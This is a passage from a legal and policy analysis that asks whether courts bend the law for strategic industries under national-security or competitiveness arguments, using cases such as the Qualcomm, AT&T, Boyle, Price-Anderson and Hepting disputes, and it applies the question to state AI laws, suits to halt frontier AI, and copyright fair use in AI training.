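The OECD's *United Kingdom* (2008) reports that the only expert Wardle consulted directly was the ambassador, who appeared to have had a role in the aircraft negotiations. Wardle never spoke to the security services himself. They said publicly that the Saudis might withdraw cooperation, but did not estimate how likely this was. In 2007 Blair defended the decision partly by saying that Britain would otherwise have lost thousands of jobs.

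The examiners proposed that when a prosecutor hears both a forbidden economic argument and a possibly legitimate security argument for dropping a case, the security argument should get strict scrutiny, and the more money is at stake, the stricter the scrutiny should be. A judge could use the same rule when an AI company that stands to lose billions of dollars from a ruling warns that the ruling would help Chinese intelligence.

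In February 2025 President Trump's executive order *Pausing Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Enforcement* (2025) directed the Attorney General to stop opening foreign bribery cases for 180 days, apart from individual exceptions. The order treated competitiveness as a matter of national security, stating that excessive enforcement harms "American economic competitiveness and, therefore, national security". The United States belongs to the same anti-bribery convention as Britain. The order governed prosecutors and did not need a judge's approval, but a judge who accepted its reasoning would have to give every competitiveness argument the deference that courts give to security arguments.

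### Qualcomm and the race to 5G

The Justice Department made a similar argument to a court in 2019 on behalf of Qualcomm, which had just lost an antitrust case. Qualcomm makes modem chips, which connect phones to mobile networks, and owns patents that all phone makers need. It sold its chips only to companies that also bought a license to those patents, a policy known as "no license, no chips". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an independent federal agency that enforces antitrust law, sued Qualcomm in 2017.

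On May 21, 2019, after a trial, Judge Lucy Koh of the federal district court in San Jose ruled that Qualcomm had used its strength in chips to make customers pay inflated prices. She ordered it to end this practice, renegotiate some contracts and license its patents to competing chipmakers. She refused to suspend her order while Qualcomm appealed, so the company asked the Ninth Circuit to suspend it.

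In July, the Justice Department sided with Qualcomm against another federal agency, the FTC. It warned in a statement of interest that the case "threatens competition, innovation, and national security", according to Decker (2019), in *Qualcomm Gets U.S. Support in Bid to Pause FTC Antitrust Ruling*. Defense and Energy Department officials also filed declarations backing Qualcomm, according to Law360's *FTC Facing Qualcomm Alone As Trump Admin Turns On Case* (2019). The departments argued that the order would weaken Qualcomm so much that it would have to cut its investment in 5G, and that China could then gain an advantage in mobile networks, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

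This was mostly a competitiveness argument, because the harm came from a company's smaller research budget, not from anything a hostile government would do with the ruling. It also left out the possibility that rival American chipmakers would invest more if Qualcomm had to license its patents to them. In September 2018, a trade commission judge had used the same concern about 5G against Qualcomm when recommending against an import ban on iPhones.

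The Ninth Circuit suspended the main parts of Koh's order in August 2019. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Qualcomm Incorporated*, three judges found serious questions about whether antitrust law required Qualcomm to license its competitors. They also accepted that the company could suffer lasting harm if it had to sign new contracts and then won its appeal.

The judges considered the departments' filings only when they weighed the public interest. Courts usually assume that a government agency's side of a case is also the public's side. The judges wrote that this case was unique because "the government itself is divided" (quoted on the blog Comparative Patent Remedies, 2019). They cited the Defense and Energy Departments' warning about national security and the Justice Department's view that the order would harm consumers, but did not find that either was correct. The filings helped Qualcomm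 because the FTC could no longer claim to speak for the whole government.

In August 2020, a different Ninth Circuit panel reversed Koh's judgment completely. It held that Qualcomm had no antitrust duty to license its competitors, and that "no license, no chips" did not put them at a disadvantage because a phone maker owed Qualcomm the same royalty whichever company's chips it used. The panel reasoned that if phone makers paid too much, that harmed them as customers but did not show harm to competition among chipmakers. It urged caution about condemning new business practices in technology markets, but it based its decision on antitrust law, not on 5G leadership or national security. The FTC did not appeal to the Supreme Court.

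The case is therefore weak evidence that courts bend the law under such pressure. The filings may have helped Qualcomm get the suspension, which let it keep its business model for a year. But the first panel doubted Koh's legal reasoning, and the second panel's decision suggests that those doubts could have justified the suspension without any mention of China.

### The break-up of AT&T

The Defense Department had a more concrete objection to the break-up of AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system and carried much of the military's communications. It had already helped the company in an earlier case, which the Justice Department brought in 1949 to separate AT&T from its equipment maker, Western Electric. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson later sent the Attorney General a letter that AT&T had prepared, saying the separation would disrupt critical defense projects and urging him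 to settle. The 1956 settlement let AT&T keep Western Electric.

The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974, this time to separate its local telephone companies from its long-distance business. The Defense Department wrote a paper predicting that the separation would substantially harm national defense, and AT&T wanted to use it as evidence. In August 1981 Judge Harold Greene considered whether AT&T had written any of the paper or obtained it improperly, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co* (1981). The following month he refused to dismiss the case, finding that the government's evidence so far pointed to antitrust violations.

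AT&T agreed to the break-up in January 1982. The Congressional Research Service's *AT and T Divestiture* records that on January 1, 1984, the company spun off its 22 local companies into seven regional ones. The defense objection did change the terms of the settlement, which required the local companies to maintain a single point of contact for national security and emergencies so that the military would not have to deal with each one separately.

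The break-up shows that a court process can produce a drastic remedy against a strategic company during the Cold War, over the Pentagon's objections. But Greene never had to choose between the antitrust laws and the military's warning, because the parties settled before he reached a verdict. In both cases the Justice Department decided how much weight to give the Defense Department, and it gave way in 1956 but not in 1982.

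### Google and two kinds of AI race

Similar arguments arose in the AI era in the case against Google's search business. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal district court in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly by paying phone makers, browser developers and wireless carriers to make it their default search engine. The Justice Department asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser, share search data with competitors, and possibly sell its Android operating system later.

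Google argued publicly that these proposals would hold back American innovation during a technological race with China. One supporter, the National Taxpayers Union, also warned in *Google Antitrust Ruling* that sharing search data could endanger national security, because others can sometimes recover people's search histories even after names are removed.

The Trump administration largely rejected Google's argument about the race with China, though it soon used the same argument against state AI laws. It kept the Biden administration's demand that Google sell Chrome. But in March 2025 it dropped a demand that Google sell its stakes in AI companies, citing the risk of unintended effects on AI.

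Mehta ruled on the remedies in September 2025. He refused to order a sale of Chrome or a conditional sale of Android, but barred exclusive contracts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025). He left Chrome and Android alone mainly because Google had not used its ownership of them to impose the illegal restrictions. He also let Google keep paying for default placement, according to Lima-Strong's *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google* (2025).

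AI strongly influenced this result. In *United States v. Google LLC*, Mehta (2025) wrote that "the emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case." He pointed to the hundreds of billions of dollars going into AI products that threatened traditional search engines. Vasant (2025) reported the ruling under the title *US judge bets AI arms race will displace Google search monopoly*.

That race was between companies, though, and most of Google's leading challengers were American. Mehta expected the competition to weaken Google's monopoly. He did not reason that the country needed a strong Google to beat China. A judge choosing an antitrust remedy has to predict whether competition will recover, so he was applying the ordinary test. He recognized that his prediction may prove too optimistic, and said he was prepared to reconsider a ban on payments if competition did not recover.

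The security argument had a narrower effect. Mehta ordered Google to share some search data, but only with competitors that meet data security standards and pose no risk to national security. These conditions address a specific danger and keep the remedy for all other competitors. The court entered its final judgment in December 2025. Google appealed the next month, and the Justice Department and most of the states that had sued then appealed too.

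### Did judges subsidize American industry?

Judges might also favor an industry because they believe the country needs it to grow, even when no one mentions a foreign rival. The legal historian Morton Horwitz made the best-known argument of this kind in *The Transformation of American Law* (1977). He claimed that in the first half of the nineteenth century, American judges reshaped the judge-made common law to help merchants and industrialists at the expense of farmers, workers and consumers. One of the main changes he described was the shift from strict liability, under which people pay for any harm they cause, to negligence, under which they pay only if they were careless.

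An example shows why he called this a subsidy. Suppose sparks from a railroad's engines burn $1,000 worth of crops each year, and no reasonable precaution would prevent the fires. Under strict liability the railroad owes the farmers $1,000. Under negligence it owes nothing, which has the same effect as taxing the farmers $1,000 and giving the money to the railroad. Voters would notice such a tax, but few follow changes in the common law.

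The example assumes that farmers could once recover their losses without proving that the railroad was careless. If earlier judges had also required that proof, the railroad gained nothing from the supposed change. Horwitz's critics have therefore argued about what the law was before industrialization as much as about what judges did afterwards. Anyone who claims that courts are bending the law for AI companies also has to establish how those courts would otherwise have ruled.

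Gary Schwartz, a law professor, tested the thesis in 1981 by studying nineteenth-century accident decisions in New Hampshire and California. He found that the courts applied negligence law strictly to railroads and other large companies and showed considerable sympathy for victims. The main exception was injured workers, who often recovered nothing, partly because courts did not hold employers responsible for accidents caused by a fellow worker. Schwartz also concluded that the requirement of fault was older than Horwitz believed.

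Schwartz's method suited the question better than a selection of famous rulings, although two states cannot represent the whole country. Later work has mostly supported him. According to Open Casebook, the historian Peter Karsten found that nineteenth-century negligence plaintiffs faced no new obstacles to recovering damages. *The Torts History Scholarship of Gary Schwartz*, a law review assessment, concludes that he read most of the record correctly but overstated the strength of the fault principle. If courts sometimes excused even careless companies, a weaker version of Horwitz's claim could still be true, especially for workers.

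### The law behind Silicon Valley

Anupam Chander's *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014) applies Horwitz's idea to the internet. It argues that American judges and legislators changed the law around 2000 to promote internet companies, just as nineteenth-century judges had changed the common law to subsidize industry. European and Asian countries had stricter rules on copyright, privacy and websites' liability for what their users post. Chander writes that an innovation Americans might celebrate could lead to imprisonment in Japan. He believes the stricter rules held back local companies, while American companies used their freedom at home to become global leaders.

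Chander's starting point, that nineteenth-century judges subsidized industry, is weaker than he suggests because Schwartz and others had already challenged it. His argument about the internet depends instead on whether lenient law, rather than capital, universities or a large domestic market, explains why American companies succeeded. The United States had all of these advantages at the same time, so a comparison with Europe and Asia cannot easily separate their effects. Chander also discloses that Google research awards supported his work, and Google was among the companies that benefited most from the rules he praises.

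Even if Chander is right about the effect, it is hard to say how much of it came from judges. Congress passed the most important protections for websites, and courts that applied them were following statutes. Judges had more freedom when they decided how broadly to read those protections and what counted as fair use. But they could have reached the same results because they valued free speech and useful new products, which Chander says American law favored, so a lenient ruling that helps a domestic industry is not evidence that the judge was thinking about foreign competition.

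## Shielding strategic industries from lawsuits and state rules

Congress gave American websites most of their protection from lawsuits, but the Supreme Court protected makers of military equipment after Congress had considered bills to do so and passed none. The erosion argument implies that judges will similarly protect AI developers, so it matters how often judges, rather than legislators or presidents, have excused a vital industry from ordinary legal duties.

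### The helicopter escape hatch

In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia during a training exercise. David Boyle, the copilot, survived the impact but drowned because he could not get out. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, under Virginia law. He argued that the copilot's escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outward, so water pressure would hold it shut in a sunken helicopter. A jury awarded him $725,000, and the case later reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988).

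A federal appeals court overturned the award, relying on a "military contractor defense" that it had recognized in another case the same day. Boyle's father objected that nothing in federal law justified such a defense. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted it 5–4, although no statute had created it.

Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that judges may displace state law without a statute in a few areas of special federal concern. He counted military design among them because officers have to trade safety against combat effectiveness. Congress had already barred people from suing the government over choices of this kind. If they could sue the contractor instead, Scalia reasoned, it would raise its prices and the government would end up paying. Under his test, state law cannot make a contractor pay for a design defect in military equipment if:

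1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications,
2. the equipment conformed to them, and
3. the contractor warned the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The Court then sent the case back so the appeals court could clarify whether a reasonable jury could still have ruled for Boyle's father.

Justice William Brennan accused the majority of making law, noting that contractors had lobbied Congress for years for such a defense and Congress had resisted. He also warned that the majority's reasoning would cover almost anything built to a government order, from a space shuttle to a mail car. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in a separate dissent that a legislature was better equipped than a court to weigh the interests involved.

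*Boyle* is the clearest case of judges doing what the erosion argument predicts. They removed a company's duty under state law for military reasons, although no statute required it. But the accident happened in peacetime, and the majority did not rely on an emergency or a foreign rival. The ruling protected the government's own design decisions, so a contractor benefits only if it carried them out.

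### Would the defense cover an AI developer?

Scalia wrote that if a procurement officer orders standard helicopters by model number, and they happen to have hatches that open outward, the government has no real interest in that feature and state law still applies. This example is a problem for AI developers because a commercial model that the Pentagon buys off the shelf is much like the standard helicopter. The developer made nearly all the design choices for other customers.

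A custom model is a harder case. Suppose the Pentagon orders a system that identifies military vehicles in drone images and requires it to be right 95% of the time. The system mistakes an ambulance for an army truck, and the victims' families sue. The developer probably fails the first condition, because the contract set a performance target but left the developer to decide how to reach it, and nobody specified the model weights that produced the error. The developer's best reply is that officials knowingly accepted a 5% error rate, which is the sort of trade-off Scalia wanted to protect. It would still have to show that it told them about any weakness it knew of, such as poor results on ambulances.

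The defense would not protect a developer whose chatbot had harmed an ordinary customer. NDIA (2015), a defense industry trade association, tried to widen it by asking the Supreme Court for a "modernized" test that would fit changes in government purchasing. The case concerned recruiting text messages that an advertising company had arranged for the Navy. In 2016 the Court ruled that a contractor that violates the government's instructions does not share the government's immunity.

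Congress has been more generous. The SAFETY Act of 2002 lets the Homeland Security Department certify anti-terrorism products. If victims of a terrorist attack sue over a certified product, the court must presume that the contractor defense applies, even if the seller sold the product to a private company. An AI developer with a security product could apply for this protection.

### A cap on nuclear liability

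In 1954 Congress let private companies build nuclear reactors, but few wanted to, because one accident could bankrupt them and insurers offered only $60 million of cover. A government study in 1957 estimated that the worst accident could destroy $7 billion of property. That year Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited total liability for an accident to $560 million, so property owners in the study's worst case would have received at most 8% of their losses.

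By 1978 the industry would have paid most of the cost of an accident that reached the cap. The U.S. Supreme Court explained that the owners of the 63 operating plants would contribute $315 million, private insurers $140 million and the federal government the remaining $105 million.

People who lived near two plants that Duke Power was building in the Carolinas challenged the act. A federal judge in North Carolina struck down the cap in March 1977. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1977), he found that the cap allowed property to be destroyed without compensation and irrationally put the cost of accidents on a few citizens.

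In *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* (1978), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court voted to reverse the lower-court judge. Six of them upheld the liability cap as an ordinary economic regulation and accepted encouraging private nuclear power as a rational purpose. They also thought victims got something in return, because companies had to waive their legal defenses after a serious accident, so nobody would need to prove carelessness. Congress had also promised to consider further help if the damage exceeded the cap.

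The majority applied its usual test to the liability cap, but it may have stretched the rules on standing to rule on it. The neighbors had not suffered a nuclear accident, but the justices let them sue because the plants would warm nearby lakes and release a little radiation, and because the trial judge had found that Duke Power would probably not finish the plants without the cap. Two years earlier, the Court had turned away poor patients who challenged a tax break for hospitals because it considered the link between the tax rule and their lack of treatment speculative.

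The other three justices would have dismissed the suit, which would have left the act in force but its constitutionality in doubt. Stevens, one of the three, acknowledged that the majority's opinion would serve the national interest by removing that doubt, but objected that "We are not statesmen; we are judges." *Judges as Statesmen* (1978), a commentary published that August, likewise described the Court as bypassing the standing requirements to uphold the act. If so, the majority bent the rules on standing for a strategic industry by agreeing to hear its opponents' suit.

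Congress has since raised the cap to roughly $16 billion. AI developers have no equivalent. In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a bill that would have protected them from some lawsuits if they published technical details of their models, but Congress did not pass it.

### Immunity for telephone companies

In January 2006 the digital rights group EFF sued AT&T on behalf of its customers. It alleged that the company had let the National Security Agency copy their calls and emails without warrants after the September 11 attacks. A retired AT&T technician said that equipment in a secret room in San Francisco copied internet traffic. The government joined the case, *Hepting v. AT&T*, and asked the judge to dismiss it, arguing that it could not go forward without exposing state secrets.

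Judge Vaughn Walker refused to dismiss the lawsuit against AT&T in July 2006. The President had already acknowledged intercepting some calls without warrants, so Walker did not accept that the subject of the lawsuit was still secret. He wrote that he would be abdicating his duty to decide cases if he deferred to a blanket claim of secrecy. He also rejected AT&T's claim to immunity, reasoning that no reasonable company could have thought the alleged "dragnet" was legal.

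The government and AT&T appealed. Before the Ninth Circuit ruled, the companies' supporters took the security argument to Congress. The Senate Intelligence Committee warned that companies facing such lawsuits might refuse to help the government again. In July 2008 Congress gave them retroactive immunity. A judge had to dismiss a suit if the Attorney General certified that the company had not helped, or that it had helped after receiving written assurance that the surveillance was lawful and authorized by the President. The judge could reject the certification only if substantial evidence did not support it.

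Walker then dismissed *Hepting* and dozens of similar suits. The customers argued on appeal that Congress had let the Attorney General decide who won pending cases. In December 2011 the Ninth Circuit unanimously upheld the immunity, finding that Congress may change the law while a case is pending and had set adequate limits on the Attorney General. It noted that the customers could still sue the government, and it revived one such lawsuit the same day. That suit later failed because the customers could not prove, with evidence the courts would consider, that the agency had collected their communications.

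### When a court refuses and Congress agrees

Judge Walker rejected the security argument in 2006, but Congress accepted it two years later. Similarly, Navy contractors facing patent suits in 1918 lost in court and then got protection from Congress. A study of whether judges bend would correctly find that they did not in either dispute, but it would miss that the people suing still lost their claims against the companies.

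In *Boyle*, by contrast, contractors lost in Congress but won in court. The difference matters to people who lose a right to sue, because a legislature can give them something in exchange. The 1918 amendment made the government pay patent owners, and Price-Anderson set up a fund for accident victims. Scalia's test gave Boyle's father no substitute for the jury's award. Congress does not always provide a substitute either, and it gave AT&T's customers none.

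An AI company that loses in court could therefore still win protection from Congress, but so far AI companies have not had enough votes there.

### Bills to override state AI laws

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Later proposals have set shorter moratoriums or offered federal rules in exchange. The June 2026 House draft from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would override state AI laws for three years and put some existing federal AI programs into law (Kelley 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Roll Call reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

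Seven weeks later Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. It would set national standards for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes his promise that the bill would keep the United States "the global leader in AI". This is a competitiveness argument for replacing state rules with federal ones, and the federal rules might be stricter than some states' current ones.

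The Senate draft of September 2026 could put judges in a more awkward position. Stan reports that it would let a developer sue in federal court over a government decision to block its model. The government would then defend the restriction on security grounds, and the developer might reply that blocking the model helps China. Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating the draft with Democrat Amy Klobuchar and had not published a text.

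Congress had passed none of these bills by mid-November. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reported that this may change because the Democrats who won the midterm elections stress the need to regulate AI. Some judges are preparing to deal with AI without help from Congress. At a bar association event, the new chief judge of the federal trial court in Northern California asked whether Congress's "inability to pass laws" would leave judges "to figure out how we're going to do this", according to Law360's *Federal Bar Discussion Looks At Courts' Role In Regulating AI*.

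### What the President can try without Congress

In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and criticized Colorado's law by name. He also told the Commerce Department to publish a list of burdensome state laws by March 11, 2026, but Jenner & Block noted in late April that no list had appeared.

The Department of Justice memorandum that set up the litigation task force in January gives two specific grounds for suing, and both look weak against most state AI laws. The first is that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the producers were in other states. The justices agreed that a state law is not automatically invalid just because it controls business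 in other states. The second ground is a conflict with existing federal regulations, but few of those deal with how companies develop AI.

Foreign policy would be a better legal basis for an argument about China. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to strike down a California law that made insurers disclose policies sold in Europe before and during the Nazi era. No federal statute prohibited the law, but the majority found that it interfered with the President's policy of settling Holocaust claims through agreements with Germany and other countries. The Justice Department could similarly argue that a state's AI disclosure rules interfere with policy toward China.

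But in *Garamendi* the government could rely on signed agreements, and it has no agreement with China that a state law requiring AI safety reports would interfere with. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court later refused to let a president's memorandum override Texas's rules of criminal procedure, even to comply with a judgment of the International Court of Justice. A judge who struck down a state AI law merely because the President wants to win the AI race would go well beyond *Garamendi* and would probably be bending the law.

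### The first lawsuits over state AI laws

The Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado's AI law in April 2026. It was the department's first intervention in a case against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Colorado's law required developers and users of AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and education.

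In its complaint, quoted by The Colorado Sun (2026), the Justice Department said that the law jeopardized the country's position as "the global AI leader". Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate said in a department press release (Justice Department, 2026) that such laws "threaten national and economic security". Neither statement described a particular military or intelligence danger, so the argument was about competitiveness, although it was phrased in terms of security. The department's legal claim was based on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection and did not depend on this argument.

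No judge has ruled on the argument. Wharton's *The Colorado AI Act, xAI, and the DOJ* reports that a federal court paused enforcement, but the state had already agreed temporarily not to enforce the law against xAI. By July the legislature had repealed the original act, according to Sequeira (2026) in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, although a new federal proposal still singled out that act. The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027. As of October, xAI's case was continuing and enforcement remained suspended, according to Mills (2026) in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*.

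xAI's lawsuit may have pushed Colorado to retreat from its AI law without a court ruling. But the governor and the attorney general had criticized the law well before xAI sued, and legislators had already delayed it. Other states have gone ahead with AI rules. Since October 1, Connecticut has required employers to disclose in certain layoff notices whether AI played a part, Mills reports.

xAI challenged a California law that requires developers to disclose what is in their training data. The company lost its request for a preliminary injunction and appealed. The state told the Ninth Circuit that the law served "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. This case is a better test than the one over Minnesota's ban on fake nude images, because disclosure rules apply to the models themselves and a developer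 can plausibly claim that disclosure helps foreign competitors.

The Minnesota judge refused xAI an emergency order because the company had requested it only three days before the law took effect. When he later denied a preliminary injunction, he found that the public interest tipped "steeply" toward the state, according to AI Challenge Watch. An argument about the AI race fits most easily under the public interest, so this finding counts slightly against the claim that courts bend technology law under competitive pressure.

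### The suit to halt frontier AI

On November 12, 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in California state court in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new advanced models. According to Swenson, they quote the companies' own leaders on the danger of AI in their complaint and argue that no other industry is allowed to treat unsafe products "as inevitable".

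The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint lists five practices as unlawful, including developing superintelligence and self-improving AI systems. By November 13 no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled, so the companies had not yet made a race argument to the judge.

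Five American companies facing a preliminary injunction in California would have a strong opportunity to argue that it would help China. The judge would mainly consider who will probably win and which side would suffer more before the case is decided. China's gain would be relevant to the second question because the order would not stop any Chinese companies. The American companies would have to explain, though, why some of their own chief executives have called for slower development.

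The judge could also end the case on ordinary grounds. Since 2004, a private plaintiff under this law has had to show that it lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. The money and staff time an organization spent responding to the practice can sometimes count, but the nonprofits would still have to prove such a loss. California judges may also decline to act under the law if the remedy would require them to settle complex economic policy or do a regulator's job, as a halt to frontier AI development might well do. A dismissal on either ground would be very weak evidence about whether courts bend for AI companies, because a judge could easily have dismissed a similar suit against an industry with no foreign rivals.

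California's own suit against OpenAI is harder to dismiss in this way because the attorney general does not have to show lost money under the unfair competition law, and he is asking for changes in one company's practices after a documented break-in. The California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. If OpenAI answers that safer testing would let China catch up, the judge will have to weigh that prediction against a harm that has already happened.

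## Copyright in AI training and the national security argument

The third premise of the erosion argument is that courts' deference to the government will extend to the rules that bind AI developers. Copyright suits over AI training are the clearest current test. Although these suits are between private parties, the Justice Department told a federal judge in New York in September 2026 that a ruling against OpenAI would harm national security.

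Copyright matters here because a developer has to copy text to train a language model on it. The developer collects billions of pages, turns them into numbers and adjusts the model until it predicts the next word well. A developer that copied the text without permission usually claims fair use as a defense.

### Where a national interest could enter fair use

The Copyright Act lists four factors that a court must consider:

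1. **The purpose and character of the use.** Courts ask whether the use is commercial and whether it is "transformative", which means that it adds something new and serves a different purpose from the original.
2. **The nature of the copyrighted work.** Copying facts is easier to justify than copying fiction.
3. **The amount copied**, compared with the whole work.
4. **The effect on the market for the work, or on its value.**

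Judges weigh the factors together without a formula, and the first and fourth usually matter most. None of the factors refers to national security or trade.

The national security argument fits best under the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market for the copied work, because of *Google v. Oracle* (2021). Google had copied about 11,500 lines of Oracle's code so that programmers who knew the Java language could write apps for Android phones. The Supreme Court ruled 6–2 that this was fair use. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that a court should consider the public benefits of the copying as well as the owner's losses. He suggested asking whether those benefits relate to copyright's concern with new creative expression, and how important they are compared with the money the owner would lose.

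Breyer offered the link to creativity as an example, so a lawyer can argue that benefits unrelated to creative expression, such as staying ahead of China, count too. The statute's list of factors is also open-ended. A judge who gave national security a little weight would therefore not violate any clear rule, and it would be hard to prove that the judge had bent the law. The evidence of bending would be stronger if the judge let a loosely argued security benefit outweigh market harm that the copyright owner had proved.

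### From lobbying to a court filing

AI companies first made the argument to the White House. In a March 2025 submission, OpenAI wrote that if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American companies lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". Google also asked for copyright rules that would permit training. In July 2025 President Trump said that nobody could run a successful AI program while paying for every article and book used to train it, and that China was not paying. The AI plan his administration published that day did not mention copyright.

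In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its recommendations for a national AI law. It said that training on copyrighted material does not violate copyright law, but encouraged Congress to consider ways for copyright owners to license their works collectively.

The government brought that position to court on September 1, 2026, when the U.S. Department of Justice filed its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) in a group of lawsuits in Manhattan. The New York Times, other news publishers and book authors accuse OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in those suits of copying their works without permission.

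### What the filing says about security

The department makes most of its security argument in the first four pages. It quotes an executive order on sustaining "America's global AI dominance" and a warning from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that failing to adopt AI could hinder national security. It then argues that legal rules making it much harder to build an AI industry "threaten national security and give a competitive advantage to foreign adversaries". In a footnote, it adds that paid licensing would put American companies at a disadvantage against rivals in countries that do not consistently respect American intellectual property.

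This is mostly a competitiveness argument. The department described no attack or act of espionage that would follow from a ruling for the Times, and it never named China. The auditors' warning was about whether government agencies use AI, which has little to do with whether OpenAI pays for newspaper articles. The department also offered no declarations, whereas defense officials submitted their own in *FTC v. Qualcomm*. It declined to take a position on whether licensing is feasible or would threaten the industry's existence, so it gave the judge no government finding to defer to on the most important factual question.

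Security comes up again briefly, near the end of the discussion of the fourth factor. The U.S. Department of Justice wrote that the creative benefits of language models "often overlap with national security interests", because the models can help officials draw inferences from facts in news articles. The department was apparently trying to satisfy Breyer's test by tying security to creativity. The link is weak because an intelligence analyst who uses a model to sort through news reports is not producing the kind of expression that copyright exists to encourage. The analyst could also use the same model if OpenAI had paid for its training data.

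Another footnote states that the government does not contend that it authorized the copying, or that the copying was for the benefit of the United States. The disclaimer refers to section 1498, under which copyright owners must seek payment from the government instead of the company when a company uses their work for the government with its consent. Without the disclaimer, OpenAI might have tried to shift its liability to the government. The department can consistently say that AI helps the country and that OpenAI did not copy articles on the government's behalf. But if the department wins, publishers will get nothing for the use of their work in training, whereas the 1918 law on military contractors at least made the government pay owners.

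### The ordinary copyright argument

The rest of the filing's argument does not depend on foreign competition. The department argues that training is transformative because a newspaper writes an article to inform readers, while a developer copies it to teach a model the patterns of language. It also argues that courts must analyze each use separately. If a chatbot reproduces a Times article for a user, that output may infringe, but in the department's view it has no bearing on whether the training was fair use.

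The hardest dispute is over what counts as market harm. Suppose a developer trains a model on romance novels, and people use it to write thousands of new ones that copy no protected text. A novelist whose books were in the training data then loses half her sales. Under a theory called market dilution, a court can count that loss against the developer. The department says it cannot, because copyright protects a novelist's own expression and not the romance genre. It points out that Joan Didion typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how his sentences worked, and that nobody thinks she owed him money for the books she later wrote.

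The analogy leaves out scale, since Didion could not write thousands of novels a week. The dispute over market dilution matters for the erosion argument because it determines whether a developer needs to mention national security at all. If dilution doesn't count, the novelist has lost nothing that copyright protects, and the developer can win on ordinary grounds. If it does count, the harm may be very large, and the developer needs an equally large public benefit to offset it. A judge who accepted market dilution and still wanted the developer to win would have the most reason to cite competition with China.

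The department also argued that only the largest technology companies could afford license fees, which would go disproportionately to "legacy media outlets". This argument concerns competition between American companies. It also makes the filing look partly like a continuation of the administration's quarrel with the press, so a judge might give the filing less weight.

### The publishers and the Copyright Office

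The news organizations replied in October, asking the judge not to find fair use and arguing that the technology companies want to copy entire articles freely, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*. Other copyright owners had already answered the claim about China in March 2025, when more than 400 actors, writers and musicians told the White House that America's lead in AI should not come at the expense of its creative industries, which also employ millions of people and export their work. By that reasoning, a ruling for OpenAI could damage one strategic industry to help another.

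Publishers can also point to the licenses that AI companies have already bought. The department acknowledged these deals but described them as payment for special access to live or paywalled material, which developers might want even if training is free.

The US Copyright Office disagrees with the Justice Department. In a May 2025 report, it concluded that some training is fair use and some is not. It thought a developer had a weak fair use claim if it used large numbers of copyrighted works commercially to produce competing material, especially if it had obtained them illegally. The Office accepted a form of the market dilution argument, and argued that supporting both the technology and the creative industries would best serve American leadership in AI.

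President Trump removed the head of the office, Shira Perlmutter, the day after the report came out, and she is challenging her removal in court. The U.S. Department of Justice told the New York judge that her interpretation "does not warrant deference", citing a 2024 Supreme Court decision that courts must interpret statutes for themselves. Under the same decision, the judge does not have to defer to the department's interpretation either.

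### Two wins for developers in 2025

In June 2025, federal judges in San Francisco issued the two best-known rulings in favor of AI developers, more than a year before the government filed its statement.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic over the books it had used to train its Claude models. Judge William Alsup found that the training was fair use and called it "transformative—spectacularly so", a phrase the Justice Department later borrowed. He rejected the dilution theory, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing books. He also let Anthropic scan print books it had bought.

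But Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books to build a permanent library. Alsup held that this was not fair use, whatever the company later did with the copies. He then allowed the authors to sue on behalf of everyone whose books were in the pirated collections, which exposed Anthropic to enormous damages. Two technology trade groups warned the appeals court that the class action threatened "America's global technological competitiveness". Anthropic settled before the appeals court could act on the warning. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

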